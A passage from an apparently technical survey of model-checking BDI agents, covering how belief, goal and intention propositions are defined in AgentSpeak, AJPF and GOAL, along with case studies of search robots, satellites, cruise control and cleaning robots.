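- 4: if the agent believes φ, it believes that it believes φ;
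- 5: if the agent does not believe φ, it believes that it does not believe φ.

D, 4 and 5 depend on which worlds the agent considers possible, but K follows from the definition of belief alone. If φ and "φ implies ψ" are both true in every such world, then so is ψ. Tautologies are true in every world, so the agent believes all of them too. Believing all tautologies and everything that follows from one's beliefs is called *logical omniscience*. Alechina and Logan trace the concept to the philosopher Hintikka in *Computationally grounded account of belief and awareness for AI agents*. For example, a logically omniscient agent that believes the laws of arithmetic also believes the correct prime factors of every 500-digit number.

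In the test case, the agent believes q under the possible-worlds definition, as it does in GOAL. The two agree because the assignments that make a GOAL belief base true serve as possible worlds. GOAL agents are therefore logically omniscient about everything their language can express. AJPF's agents believe the consequences they can derive with their own language's rules, while AgentSpeak's agents believe only what they have stored.

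Listing every possible world can also make a model very large. In *A Computationally Grounded Framework for Cognitive Attitudes*, de Lima, Lorini and colleagues (2024) consider a card game in which four players each hold five cards from a set of 50. A model that lists every alternative has 5.5 × 10^23 states.

One framework derives the possible worlds from belief bases. A state consists of one belief base per agent and the facts about the environment. An agent *explicitly* believes whatever is in its base, and *implicitly* believes whatever is true in every state where everything in its base is true. In the test case, the agent explicitly believes p and the rule, and only implicitly believes q. *Rethinking Epistemic Logic with Belief Bases* (2018) recommends this distinction for agents that need time to draw inferences, because such agents do not believe everything they could deduce.

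Implicit belief in this framework satisfies axiom K but not D, 4 or 5. If the belief base contains both p and "not p", no state satisfies it, so the agent implicitly believes everything, which violates D. Axioms 4 and 5 require the agent to have the same belief base in every state it considers possible.

An older approach, from *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning*, keeps possible worlds but adds an awareness condition. In the version that Alechina and Logan describe, an agent explicitly knows a formula only if the formula is true in all the relevant worlds and the agent is aware of it. An agent that is unaware of q can then explicitly know p and "p implies q" without explicitly knowing q.

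### Grounding belief in the program

In *Computationally Grounded Theories of Agency*, Wooldridge (2000) calls a theory of agency *computationally grounded* if it has an interpretation in terms of some concrete computational model. He argues that without such an interpretation, nobody can claim that the theory expresses properties of real multi-agent systems.

Alechina and Logan argue that ordinary possible-worlds logics of belief fail this test. Such a logic needs a relation that links each state to the worlds the agent considers possible there, but a typical agent program contains no such relation. A model checker would have to derive one from the code, and there is no general method for this. The knowledge operator, defined later in this report, uses a relation built from agents' data, but Alechina and Logan object that it still makes agents logically omniscient.

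One proposal is to read beliefs directly off the agent's memory. Each memory location holds one of finitely many values, and a fixed translation turns values into beliefs. If the location for a temperature sensor contains 20, the agent believes that it is 20°C outside. Several values can translate into the same belief. For example, every reading above 20 could translate into "it is warm". The translation does not depend on whether the belief is true. If a sensor fails, the agent may have no belief about the temperature, and if two sensors disagree, it may believe both a proposition and its negation.

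This method works even for agents that store no explicit beliefs, such as a robot that turns right when its left sensor fires. For languages with a belief base, the method amounts to looking up the atom there. Bordini and colleagues took their property language from a logic with possible-worlds semantics, but in practice they looked beliefs up in the belief base. Alechina and Logan think this is inevitable when verifying real agent programs.

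For SimpleAPL, Alechina and colleagues prove that a translated belief query is true in a state of the logical model exactly when the agent's test of that query would succeed in that state. A proof about the formula therefore also shows which belief tests succeed when the program runs.

Grounding does not rule out inference. According to Alechina and Logan, it is safe to treat an agent as believing the consequences of its beliefs under two conditions:

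1. The consequences are ones that the agent's own reasoning procedure can actually derive.
2. The procedure finishes quickly compared with the time between states in the model.

A small set of rules that always terminates usually meets both conditions. Rules that involve arithmetic may run forever, and then the agent never derives some of the beliefs attributed to it. If the model samples the agent every ten minutes, one remedy is to count as beliefs only what the rules derive in ten minutes. The safest option is to make each inference a separate step of the transition system.

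These conditions matter for safety. Suppose a robot believes "there is smoke" and "smoke implies fire", and starts its evacuation plan when it believes "there is fire". Under K, it believes there is fire as soon as it believes there is smoke. If the real program takes a minute to apply the rule, the robot will pass a check that relies on K even though it doesn't start evacuating during that minute.

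Once belief is grounded, it no longer follows general logical principles of its own. An agent's beliefs need not be consistent, and the agent need not believe their consequences or know what it believes. A proof can rely on any of these properties only if someone has first shown that it holds for the program in question. Grounding also makes results harder to compare, because B_a q can be true in one language and false in another for the same stored information.

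Alechina and Logan report that the textbook *Reasoning about Knowledge* treats this lack of interesting properties as a shortcoming. They regard it as intentional, because the properties of belief should come from the agent's architecture and program. Their position is better for verification, because an engineer who wants beliefs to be consistent needs to check whether the program keeps them consistent, and a logic that includes axiom D already assumes that they are.

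### The case for checking choices against beliefs

A grounded belief proposition describes the inside of a program and may be false of the world. In *Practical Verification*, Dennis and colleagues make a virtue of this. They argue that engineers should verify the choices an agent makes given its beliefs, without modelling the physical world. The argument has four premises:

1. Exhaustive verification of an autonomous system together with its physical environment is impossible, because the environment is continuous and unpredictable.
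2. A detailed model of the environment contains many assumptions, buried in code where users and even the modellers may overlook them.
3. These systems already divide into a control system, which handles continuous matters such as steering, and an agent, which replaces a human pilot or operator. The main question about the agent is whether it decides as a human operator would, given the same information.
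4. The outside world affects the agent's choices only through percepts and messages. Engineers can list these from the code, and a model checker can then try all combinations of them without any theory of which ones the world will produce.

They conclude that the model checker should examine the agent alone. A separate proof then takes facts about sensors, motors and communication as explicit premises. The safety requirement "always, not bad" becomes "always, the agent believes not bad", and "eventually good" becomes "eventually, the agent believes good".

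Their wording of the safety requirement conflates the two kinds of negation. The formula puts "not" inside the belief, but they explain it as saying that the agent never believes that something bad happens, which puts "not" outside. An agent with no information about danger meets the requirement as they explain it but, without the closed-world assumption, fails the requirement as the formula states it. AJPF's formulas can express only the version with "not" outside the belief, which is weaker for any agent with consistent beliefs.

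The fourth premise is hard to satisfy in full. If each of n percepts can be present or absent, there are 2^n combinations every time the percepts change, so seven percepts give 128. To limit this growth in their satellite study, Dennis and colleagues restricted the percepts in most experiments and let them change only when the agent acted. This treats reasoning as instantaneous, so the check cannot find errors that occur only when percepts change while the agent is making a decision.

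### Three case studies

In the first case study, the search robot operates on a three-by-three grid. At each point the model checker tried both possibilities, that the robot sees a human and that it does not. Dennis and colleagues verified that if the robot believes it can leave, it believes either that it has found the human or that the area is empty. They also verified that if the robot never believes it sees a human, it eventually believes it has been in each of the nine squares.

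They then added three assumptions: the robot believes it sees a human exactly when it is in the human's square, it believes it is in a square exactly when it is there, and the human stays still. From these and the second verified property, an automatic theorem prover derived that the robot eventually finds the human. Without the assumption that the human stays still, the proof fails, because the robot and the human might keep missing each other.

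The same method extends to a team in which a second robot lifts rubble. The model checker examined each robot separately. The searcher sends a message when it believes it has found a human, and the lifter eventually believes the human is free if it receives the message. So if every message arrives, whenever the searcher believes it has found a human, the lifter eventually believes the human is free. Reaching this conclusion doesn't require building the much larger model of both robots together.

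The second case study concerns satellites that fly in formation in low Earth orbit. Each satellite has thrusters along the x, y and z axes, and each thruster has a spare fuel line. The table gives five of the results.

| Verified property | Main assumptions | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A satellite eventually believes it is maintaining the middle position | It receives a plan on request, and after executing the plan it believes it is in position; no thruster fails | 33 | 10 s |
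| It eventually believes this, or believes that a thruster is broken | It receives a plan on request; any thruster may fail | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
| It eventually believes it is maintaining the position although the x thruster may fail | As in the first row, but x may fail; changing the fuel line always works, and a failure never forces it to abort | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
| The leader eventually believes that the four satellites are in a line | Every satellite it instructs reports back | 1,381 | 18 min 6 s |
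| Whenever the leader believes they are in a square, it eventually believes they are in a line | Every satellite it instructs reports back | 3,333 | 1 h 5 min 21 s |

The results depend heavily on the assumptions. In the first row, one assumption is that a satellite which executes its plan will come to believe it is in position. The model checker shows that the agent asks for the plan, executes it and then maintains the position. In the third row, Dennis and colleagues left out failures of the y and z thrusters because including them made the problem too large.

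Model checking nevertheless found faults in the satellite software, which the team had written without verification in mind and had tested in simulation and on physical hardware. In some situations the agent had no suitable plan, for instance when it learned of a broken thruster after it had aborted the manoeuvre, or when a repaired thruster broke again. The team added plans for these cases.

The third case study is a car with adaptive cruise control. Loos and colleagues had already used the theorem prover KeYmaera to prove that cars do not collide if they follow certain rules about distance and acceleration. Dennis and colleagues wrote an agent that also tries to drive at the speed limit and, in a second version, follows the British rules for overtaking. They verified that the agent accelerates only if it believes it is a safe distance from the car in front, and changes lane only if it believes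 that this is safe. So if these beliefs are correct, the agent obeys the corresponding rules in the earlier proof.

The car needs the belief "safe" to accelerate, and it brakes if it loses that belief, unless the driver is already braking. A sensor that stops reporting therefore slows the car down. If the programmer had instead used the atom "danger" and let the car accelerate whenever it lacked that belief, the same fault would have let it speed up.

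### When the belief is false

An agent can make the right choice given its beliefs and still do harm because a belief is false. Suppose the calculation behind "safe" leaves out the distance a car covers during its reaction time. At 30 metres per second, with a reaction time of half a second, the error is 15 metres. The agent then believes it is safe before it is, and accelerates towards the car in front. The property "Always, if the car accelerates, it believes it is safe" still holds. The search robot with the dead camera also satisfies both of its verified properties, even though it leaves the survivor behind.

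Dennis and colleagues accept that their guarantees cover the system's decisions, not its external effects. They reply that the method makes the dependence on true beliefs explicit. The theorem about finding the human explicitly assumes that the sensors are correct, so engineers know what they still have to establish by testing the sensors or analysing the control system. A model of the whole environment would depend on similar assumptions but might leave them implicit. Human operators also make mistakes when their instruments are wrong, and the agent replaces only the operator.

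This is a good defence of dividing the work if somebody does the other half, but it does not show that the stated assumptions are realistic. The search robot's theorem requires that, at every moment, the robot believes it is in a square exactly when it is there. In the code that Dennis and colleagues print, the robot adds the belief that it is in the new square before it moves. The assumption is false between those two operations, so the theorem applies to this program only if the labelled states exclude that interval.

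Sensors also take time. The parcel robot needs a step to notice a delivery, and a cleaning robot that Bordini and colleagues verified can briefly continue to believe garbage is present after another robot has burned it. A more realistic assumption would allow a delay between a fact and the corresponding belief. The proof about the search robot would then also need to show that the robot stays in each square long enough for its camera to register a human.

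Dennis and colleagues hope to replace the assumption of perfect sensors with probabilities. Their example theorem is that if sensors and actions are each reliable 98% of the time, then in 97% of cases the agent never believes it is in a bad state. This result is still about the agent's beliefs, so engineers would need a further calculation to find how often the agent actually reaches a bad state.

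## What goal and intention propositions say

An engineer can check a belief against the environment, since Bd is correct when d holds, but goals and intentions exist only in the agent's program. The meaning of a goal proposition therefore depends on where the tool reads the goal from, and agent languages store goals in different places.

### Plan stacks in AgentSpeak

An AgentSpeak plan has a trigger, a condition on the agent's beliefs and a body of steps. The trigger is an event, such as a new belief or a new achievement goal. A step in the body may also be an achievement goal, which creates another event and needs another plan. The interpreter puts the new plan on top of the old one, so the agent's activity consists of stacks of partly executed plans. A stack is suspended while its latest goal waits for a plan.

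Bordini and colleagues use two definitions from Bordini and Moreira, in *Proving BDI properties of agent-oriented programming languages*:

- Int f ("the agent intends f") is true if the achievement goal f triggered a plan in one of the agent's stacks, active or suspended.
- Des f ("the agent desires f") is true if Int f is true, or if an event for the achievement goal f is waiting for a plan.

In the cleaning example, robot r1 carries garbage to robot r2, which burns it. When r1 notices garbage, its garbage plan posts the goals stop(check), take(garb,r2) and continue(check) in turn. The plan for take(garb,r2) begins by posting ensure_pick(garb). The table starts when r1 has finished with stop(check).

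| What has just happened | Plans in the stack | Goal waiting for a plan | True Des propositions | True Int propositions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r1 has finished stop(check) | garbage | none | none | none |
| The garbage plan posts take | garbage | take | take | none |
| r1 selects a plan for take | garbage, take | none | take | take |
| The take plan posts ensure_pick | garbage, take | ensure_pick | take, ensure_pick | take |
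| r1 selects a plan for ensure_pick | garbage, take, ensure_pick | none | take, ensure_pick | take, ensure_pick |

AgentSpeak programmers call each stack an intention. In the first row, r1 has a stack but no Int proposition is true, because a new belief triggered the garbage plan and the definition counts only achievement goals. continue(check) is not a desire in any row, although the garbage plan already contains it as a later step.

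A desire can also disappear without success. If no plan applies to a waiting goal f, Bordini and colleagues' SPIN translation discards the event, and Des f becomes false, just as it would if the agent had completed a plan for f. The stack that posted the goal never resumes, because only completing a plan for f would reactivate it.

### Goals and selected plans in AJPF

In AJPF, G_a f is true if f belongs to agent a's set of goals. I_a f is true if, in addition, the agent has selected a plan that can achieve f. Dennis and colleagues let each language's interpreter determine the set of goals. Their toolkit for writing interpreters derives the goals from the agent's intentions instead of storing them in a separate list. Each intention is a table that pairs steps still to be done with the events that led to them. A goal belongs to the set once the agent has committed to it, meaning that it appears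 among these events.

In one of their examples, a robot has the goal clean(), and its plan is to commit to goto(room1) and then to vacuum(room1). At this point the robot intends clean(), but goto(room1) is only a planned step. It becomes a goal when the robot commits to it, and an intention when the robot selects a plan for it, which is to work out a route, follow it and enter the room. Throughout, G vacuum(room1) is false, even though vacuuming comes next.

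The same rule can affect an agent's initial goals. The toolkit introduces them as steps to carry out under a special "start" event, so they may not yet count as goals in the first state. The formula "G clean() implies eventually B tidy(room1)" would then be true only because G clean() is false at the start. Putting "always" in front of the formula avoids this problem.

The toolkit also distinguishes goals to achieve a state, goals to perform an action and goals to test a belief, but a G proposition does not show which type a goal is. When Dennis and colleagues implemented GOAL with the toolkit, they represented the agent's basic actions as goals to perform an action. They had to change the method that lists goals so that it returned only achievement goals, because otherwise every action would have appeared in the labels as something the agent wanted.

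### Goal bases in GOAL

In GOAL, Gψ is true if the formula ψ is a member of the goal base. Dennis and colleagues restate the rules by which the goal base changes:

- After an action, the agent deletes every goal that its new beliefs entail.
- "adopt φ" adds φ and every logical consequence of φ that the agent does not already believe. It is undefined if the agent believes φ or if φ is a contradiction.
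- "drop φ" deletes every goal that entails φ.

Suppose a robot believes that a door is closed and adopts the goal "delivered and closed". It also acquires the goal "delivered", but not "closed", because it believes the door is already closed. The robot then opens the door and delivers the parcel. The goal "delivered" disappears, but "delivered and closed" remains, so the robot still has a reason to shut the door. An AJPF formula can mention only atoms, so it can't mention this remaining goal. Both G delivered and G closed are now false, and someone reading the labels could wrongly conclude that the robot has finished.

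Had the programmer tried to adopt the two atoms separately, the robot really would have finished, with the door open.

Yang and Holvoet represent the goal base as a set of atoms, so their version raises the same issue. In their formal definition, each action removes from the goal base any atom that the agent now believes. In the seven-block example, block 3 is already on the table, where it should end up, so the first move deletes the atom on(3,0). If block 3 were later lifted, nothing in the goal base would require putting it back. Their algorithm avoids this by comparing every state with the complete set of desired beliefs. The algorithm also uses a narrower notion, a-goal f, which is true when f is desired and not yet believed. If somebody lifted block 3 off the table, a-goal on(3,0) would become true.

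### What the definitions guarantee

Some formulas about goals are true of every program written in a given language. Checking them can reveal a bug in the verification tool but gives no information about the agent.

| Requirement | AgentSpeak | AJPF | GOAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whatever the agent intends, it also desires (or has as a goal) | guaranteed | guaranteed | no intention propositions |
| The agent never has a goal that it believes achieved | check | depends on the language | guaranteed if true at the start and only actions change beliefs |
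| The agent keeps a goal unless it comes to believe it achieved | check | depends on the language | guaranteed under the same condition if the program never uses "drop" |
| The agent's goals are consistent with one another | check | depends on the language | check |
| Every goal eventually gets a plan | check | check | no plans to select |

The second row fails for r1. To travel to L, r1 takes one step towards it and then posts the goal go(L) again. The trip ends when r1 is already at L and the plan that applies does nothing. Every trip therefore ends with r1 adopting the goal of going to where it already believes it is. This is ordinary and harmless in AgentSpeak, but the corresponding "adopt" would be undefined in GOAL.

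Bordini and colleagues say that AgentSpeak assumes an agent's goals are consistent. The interpreter does not enforce this, so one stack can contain the goal of opening a door while another contains the goal of closing it. GOAL does not allow a single goal that contradicts itself, but an agent can adopt p as a goal and later adopt "not p", as long as it believes neither.

### Intention in logic

Logicians have asked more of an intention than membership of a data structure. The standard theory comes from Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment*. Meyer, Broersen and Herzig (2015), in *BDI Logics*, give a simplified version in three steps:

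1. An agent has φ as an *achievement goal* if it prefers that φ eventually hold and believes that φ is false now.
2. It has φ as a *persistent goal* if it has φ as an achievement goal and will keep it until it believes either that φ holds or that φ will never hold.
3. It *intends* φ if it has φ as a persistent goal and believes that some action of its own will eventually bring φ about.

The second step refers to the future, so no tool could decide whether an agent intends φ by inspecting its memory in one state. Under this definition, an agent that gives up too early never had the intention. In AgentSpeak, however, Int f can be true now whatever the agent does next, and persistence is a separate requirement that a program may fail. AgentSpeak's definition is more useful for verification because an engineer wants to find agents that give up too early.

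The logical theory has also had trouble with ordinary behaviour. *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* (Creel, Menzel and Ioerger, 2007) sets out three objections by Singh. The first is that an agent cannot intentionally perform the same type of action twice in a row, because it would have to believe that it had not just performed it. This is a problem for r1, whose arm may need three attempts to pick up a piece of garbage. The second is that an agent with two intentions must know in advance how it will interleave their steps, whereas an AgentSpeak interpreter takes steps from each stack in turn. The third is that, under certain assumptions, an agent's persistent goals come true without the agent having to act. The paper repairs the theory by tying each intended action to an expected outcome, adding a weaker kind of intention that requires no complete plan, and changing the assumptions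 about procrastination.

*Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) gives each agent separate sets of possible worlds for its beliefs, goals and intentions, rather than defining intention in terms of belief and preference. Each world is a branching tree of possible futures, and an agent intends φ if φ is true in all its intention worlds. Further axioms connect the attitudes. For example, if an agent intends that φ be possible, it also has this as a goal and believes that φ is possible. In AgentSpeak, an agent desires whatever it intends, but it need not believe that its goals are achievable.

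### Foreseen side effects

Someone can go to the dentist for a filling, knowing it will hurt, without intending to be in pain. Possible-worlds theories have difficulty capturing this. If the agent is in pain in every world where it gets the filling, then it is in pain in all of its goal worlds, so pain counts as a goal.

Cohen and Levesque require every goal world to be one that the agent believes possible, so whatever the agent believes inevitable is true in all its goal worlds. They rely on persistence to keep the agent from intending side effects, because an agent that might stop believing that a side effect will occur is not committed to it. Rao and Georgeff object that this fails for an agent that will always believe fillings hurt. In their own theory, every belief world has a matching goal world, but there can also be goal worlds that match no belief world. In one of these, the agent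 gets its filling without pain, so pain is not a goal.

Even with the repair, an agent intends every tautology, and if it intends both φ and that φ imply ψ, it also intends ψ. A companion paper, *Asymmetry Thesis and Side-Effect Problems in Linear-Time and Branching-Time Intention Logics*, acknowledges that the theory captures only a weak form of Bratman's asymmetry thesis. According to that thesis, it is irrational to intend to do something while believing that one will not do it, but not irrational to intend it without believing that one will.

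AgentSpeak's propositions avoid the problem, because looking up one atom never involves another. If the program posts the goal filled(tooth) and never the goal pain, Des pain is false in every state. But this makes some reassuring results nearly worthless. Suppose a warehouse robot clears its path by pushing trolleys in front of a fire exit, and believes that this will block the exit. The formula "always, not Int blocked(exit)" holds, because no goal in the program is named blocked(exit). An engineer worried about the exit should instead check "always, not blocked(exit)", or require that the robot never push a trolley while it believes this will block the exit. That requirement can be checked only if the program stores the belief.

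In Yang and Holvoet's treatment of GOAL, goals again have side effects, because the rules in the knowledge base apply to goals as well as to beliefs. In the seven-block example, seven goals produce 25 desired beliefs. One of them is clear(7), which means that block 7 has nothing on top, although the programmer specified only where each block should rest. If a knowledge base contained the rule "filled implies pain", an agent that wanted a filling would have pain among its desired beliefs. A label built from desired beliefs therefore mixes the goals the programmer specified with their consequences under the rules.

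### Three strategies of commitment

Rao and Georgeff leave open how long an agent should keep an intention, and define three strategies. With I for "intends" and the CTL path quantifiers A and E, they are:

- *Blind commitment:* I(A eventually φ) implies A [I(A eventually φ) weak until Bφ].
- *Single-minded commitment:* I(A eventually φ) implies A [I(A eventually φ) weak until (Bφ or not B(E eventually φ))].
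- *Open-minded commitment:* I(A eventually φ) implies A [I(A eventually φ) weak until (Bφ or not G(E eventually φ))].

A blindly committed agent keeps its intention until it believes it has succeeded. A single-minded agent may also drop the intention when it no longer believes success is possible, and an open-minded agent may also drop it when it no longer has the goal.

Blind commitment is easy to express with labels. An achievement goal f already means that f should eventually hold, so the requirement becomes "always, Int f implies (Int f weak until Bel f)". The parcel robot's requirement, "Gd weak until Bd", is a version of this for goals.

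Even so, r1 fails the formula for f = continue(check). The plan for this goal takes r1 back to where it found the garbage and resumes the search, and then the goal disappears. r1 never believes continue(check), because the atom names a procedure, not a state of the world. The engineer therefore has to find a belief that marks success, and the result of the check depends on choosing the right one. Here that belief is checking(slots), which the plan adds just before its last step, and the formula "always, Int continue(check) implies (Int continue(check) weak until Bel checking(slots))" holds.

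Rao and Georgeff prove that a blindly committed agent will always come to believe that it has succeeded. "Weak until" allows the agent either to reach that belief or to keep the intention forever, and a separate axiom rules out the second case by requiring agents to give up every intention eventually. They concede that this result does not depend on whether the agent acts on its intentions, and they prove another for single-minded agents that perform only intended actions and keep the relevant beliefs. A real program may not satisfy this requirement, so the axiom needs checking. The parcel robot violates the counterpart for goals, "always, Gd implies eventually not Gd", on the run where every drop fails.

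Open-minded commitment becomes "always, Int f implies (Int f weak until (Bel f or not Des f))", which constrains an AgentSpeak agent very little. An intention and the corresponding desire usually vanish together when a plan ends or the interpreter discards it, so an agent that abandoned all its goals at random would satisfy the formula. It rules out only the case where the agent loses its plan for f, does not believe f, and still has f waiting as a goal. In AJPF the corresponding formula constrains an agent more, since a language may let a plan fail while the goal stays.

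### Believing that a goal is impossible

The single-minded strategy contains B(E eventually φ), which puts a temporal formula inside a belief. Neither AgentSpeak's property language nor AJPF's permits this. As with undelivered(parcel), a separate atom gets around the restriction. If the parcel robot r adds impossible(d) to its belief base when its gripper reports a permanent jam, the requirement becomes "always, Gd implies (Gd weak until (Bd or B impossible(d)))".

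This is closer to Cohen and Levesque than to Rao and Georgeff. Rao and Georgeff's agent may give up as soon as it stops believing that success is possible, whereas r requires it to believe that success is impossible. An agent with no opinion may therefore give up under Rao and Georgeff's rule but not under r. Using an atom possible(d) and the condition "not B possible(d)" would restore Rao and Georgeff's rule, but if the programmer forgot to add possible(d), the agent could give up at any time and still pass.

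Nothing in the logic connects impossible(d) to d. If r adds the belief impossible(d) after a single failed drop, the formula still holds, even though r abandons a parcel that a second attempt might have delivered. So the engineer has to establish separately that r acquires this belief only when it is true.

The property "always, B impossible(d) implies always not d" does not reliably test whether r's belief that delivery is impossible is true, because r gives up once it has that belief. After that, d never happens, so the check succeeds however premature the belief was. A better test uses a modified program in which r keeps trying after it has added impossible(d). If d ever occurs in a run of that program after r has acquired the belief, the belief was false. This test still relies on the model of the gripper, and it covers only the attempts that r's plans contain. It does not establish whether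 r could have succeeded in some other way, which is a question about r's abilities.

### What a goal proposition leaves out

A label records that an agent has a goal and nothing else about it. Several features that affect behaviour are missing.

If r1 has two goals waiting, both Des propositions are true whichever comes first in the queue. Because a set cannot contain the same proposition twice, two deliveries of the same kind look like one. A formula such as "not Bg until Bf" can constrain the order of the results, but it cannot express the order in which the agent intends to pursue them.

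The formula "G deliver and G extinguish_fire" does not specify which goal has priority, so it is true both of a robot that puts the fire first and of one that puts the parcel first. To tell them apart, the engineer can require particular behaviour, such as "always, if the robot has both goals, it does not pick up a parcel until it believes the fire is out".

LTL has no clock, so it cannot directly express a deadline like noon. A program can use an atom such as delivered_by_noon, but its own code has to decide when noon has passed, and a fault in that code affects both the agent and the state label.

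Intention propositions don't record why an agent has an intention. AgentSpeak's plan stack shows that r1 wants to pick up the garbage in order to take it to r2, but the definition of Int collects the goals from all the stacks into one set and loses that link. According to Meyer and colleagues, Bratman allows an agent to abandon an intention when it has achieved it, believes it impossible, or has abandoned another intention that this one was meant to serve. Labels can express the first case and, with an extra atom, the second, but the third needs the link. For example, if a robot is driving to the dock and has just cancelled a delivery there, it should turn round unless it also needs to recharge at the dock. The propositions "intends to reach the dock" and "intends to recharge" could both be true whether or not the robot intends to recharge there.

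### Goals that are more than a state to reach

A *maintenance goal* is a goal to keep something true, such as a sufficient battery charge. The definitions above do not suit such goals well. In GOAL, an agent could not adopt the battery goal while the battery was charged, because it would already believe the goal was achieved. Cohen and Levesque's achievement goals likewise require the agent to believe that the desired state does not yet hold. The toolkit behind AJPF has a type for maintenance goals, but in 2011 Dennis and colleagues listed it as unsupported. Rao and Georgeff note that their axiom about eventually giving up intentions also applies to maintenance goals, and suggest restricting it to intentions to act if this is unwanted.

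In AgentSpeak, a programmer can write a plan that posts the goal recharge whenever the belief charged disappears. The proposition Des recharge is then true only after the belief has disappeared, so while the battery is full, no label shows that the agent aims to keep it charged. The formula "always, not B charged implies eventually B charged" can still express the plan's purpose. The stricter "always, B charged" fails if the plan reacts only after the belief disappears.

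*An Operational Semantics for the Goal Life-Cycle in BDI Agents* extends the agent language CAN to cover both kinds of goal. It gives each goal a status and specifies what happens when an agent suspends or aborts a goal of any common type. A tool that included this status in its labels could distinguish a maintenance goal the agent is only monitoring from one it is acting to restore. It could also distinguish an aborted goal from an achieved one, which Des f cannot do.

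Achieving and maintaining are two simple cases of a *temporally extended goal*, a goal that is itself a temporal formula. Rao and Georgeff's logic already allows these, since an agent can have any formula as a goal. Suppose that r starts at its base and has to deliver the parcel and then return. It needs the goal "eventually (d and eventually base)". Two separate goals, d and base, would not work in GOAL, because r believes base from the outset and so cannot adopt it as a goal.

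A program can pursue such a goal by storing the formula and rewriting it after each state to describe what remains to be done. While d is false, the formula stays the same. When d becomes true while r is away from the base, the formula becomes "eventually base". When r returns to the base, the goal is complete. An "always φ" goal stays unchanged while φ holds and fails as soon as φ becomes false.

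This example has only two unfinished stages, so a tool can give each its own atomic proposition, such as G deliver_then_return and G return. An ordered list of goals, as in vGOAL, achieves much the same for simple sequences. The model checker can find out whether r delivers the parcel and comes back without these propositions, by testing "eventually (d and eventually base)" directly on the runs. It needs them to check whether r still has the goal, for example whether r keeps trying to return after a failed attempt. For that, somebody has to make sure that the program moves from one stage to the next at the right moment.

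## Which properties have been checked, and with what results

Most published checks on BDI agents combine a few belief, goal and action propositions in one of a small number of forms. The table gives five of these forms, using the parcel robot r as an example.

| Requirement | Formula | Reading for the parcel robot |
|---|---|---|
| A belief is never false | always (B f implies f) | Whenever r believes the parcel has arrived, it has arrived |
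| A goal is eventually believed achieved | always (G f implies eventually B f) | Whenever r has the goal of delivering the parcel, it will believe sooner or later that it has done so |
| A goal leads to action | always (G f implies eventually "r does a") | Whenever r has the goal, it will sooner or later try to drop the parcel |
| An action occurs only when the agent holds a given belief | always ("r does a" implies B f) | r drops the parcel only when it believes it is at the destination |
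| A goal is kept until believed achieved | always (G f implies (G f weak until B f)) | r does not give up the delivery before it believes it has made it |

A robot can meet the requirement that it eventually believes its goal is achieved by adding the belief "delivered" to its belief base, even if it has not delivered the parcel. Also requiring that its beliefs are never false guarantees that the parcel arrives. The formula for "a goal leads to action" does not connect the action to the goal, so an agent that performs the action for some other reason also passes.

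The result of checking a rule about when an agent may act depends on when the action proposition is true. In the AgentSpeak tools, "Does r drop" is true just before the environment carries out the action. AJPF's "A_r drop" is true afterwards, and stays true until another action changes the environment. Suppose r believes it is holding the parcel and loses this belief when it drops it. "Always, A_r drop implies B_r holding" then fails in AJPF, although r had the belief when it decided to drop the parcel. The problem does not arise if the rule uses a belief that the action leaves unchanged, such as r's belief about its location.

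AJPF also lacks "weak until", so the persistence requirement needs the operator "release". In the textbook definition, "ψ releases φ" means that φ holds up to and including the moment when ψ first holds, or forever if ψ never does. "G f weak until B f" therefore becomes "B f releases (G f or B f)". Dennis and colleagues print the definition with the two operands reversed, so the operator is worth trying on a small example first.

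### The cleaning robots

Bordini and colleagues checked six specifications for two robots programmed in AgentSpeak. Robot r1 collects garbage and robot r2 burns it. They work on a five-by-five grid, with r2 beside an incinerator at position (2,2) and garbage at random positions. While r1 has the belief checking(slots), it visits the squares in turn. It deletes that belief when it finds garbage and restores it when it returns from r2.

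The translation for the model checker Spin turns each agent into a process. Each reasoning cycle has four indivisible parts: reading messages, revising beliefs, choosing an event and executing one step of a plan. Spin tries every order in which the two robots can carry out these parts, so one may act several times before the other revises its beliefs. The translation also needs upper limits on, for example, the number of beliefs and unfinished plans. If an agent exceeds a limit, verification stops with an error.

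In the specifications, a bare atom such as garbage(r2) describes the environment.

| No. | Formula | Reading | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | always (Bel r1 garbage(r1) implies eventually garbage(r2)) | If r1 believes there is garbage in its square, there will be garbage in r2's square | fails |
| 2 | always ((pos(r1,2,2) and Does r1 drop(garb)) implies eventually Des r1 go(back)) | If r1 drops garbage at the incinerator, it will want to go back | holds |
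| 3 | eventually (Int r1 take(garb,r2) and eventually Does r1 drop(garb)) | At some point r1 intends to take garbage to r2, and it then drops garbage | holds |
| 4 | eventually (Int r1 continue(check) and Bel r1 checking(slots)) | At some point r1 intends to continue its search and believes it is searching | holds |
| 5 | always (Des r1 continue(check) implies eventually Does r1 next(slot)) | If r1 wants to continue its search, it will move to the next square | holds |
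| 6 | always (Does r1 next(slot) implies (not pos(r1,2,2) and Bel r1 checking(slots))) | r1 moves to the next square only if it is not at the incinerator and believes it is searching | holds |

Specification 5 has the form "a goal leads to action", and specification 6 includes a rule that r1 acts only when it holds a given belief. None of the six specifications requires that a belief is never false or that r1 keeps a goal until it believes it has achieved that goal.

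Bordini and colleagues expected specification 1 to hold, but it fails when r1 brings the last piece of garbage to the incinerator. After dropping it, r1 believes there is garbage in its square, which is also r2's square. r2 burns the garbage before r1 next revises its beliefs, so for a moment r1 still believes garbage(r1). But the grid is clean, so there will never be garbage in r2's square again.

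The robots have done their job, so the fault is in the specification, which is written as if r1's belief meant there was still garbage to deliver. Adding "and Bel r1 checking(slots)" to the condition would exclude this case, because r1 lacks that belief throughout the trip.

One successful delivery is enough to satisfy Specification 3, so it would still hold if r1 delivered the first piece of garbage and then wandered around forever with the second. Checking "Always, Int r1 take(garb,r2) implies eventually Does r1 drop(garb)" would catch this failure.

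Earlier versions of the system contained faults. In one version, the search route did not skip r2's square, so r1 could ask to move to the next square while standing at the incinerator, which specification 6 forbids. In another, the plan for dealing with garbage had no condition attached, so r1 reacted to garbage it passed while already carrying another piece. This happens only if the second piece lies on r1's route, and the model checker found such a layout because it checks every one.

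Checking specification 4 in Spin took 66 seconds and covered 333,413 states. Java PathFinder, working on a Java translation of the same agents, covered 236,946 states and took almost 19 hours. Much of this time was due to the garbage being placed at random. With the two pieces fixed at (1,1) and (3,3), Spin took about 5 seconds and Java PathFinder took 77 seconds.

### AJPF's experiments

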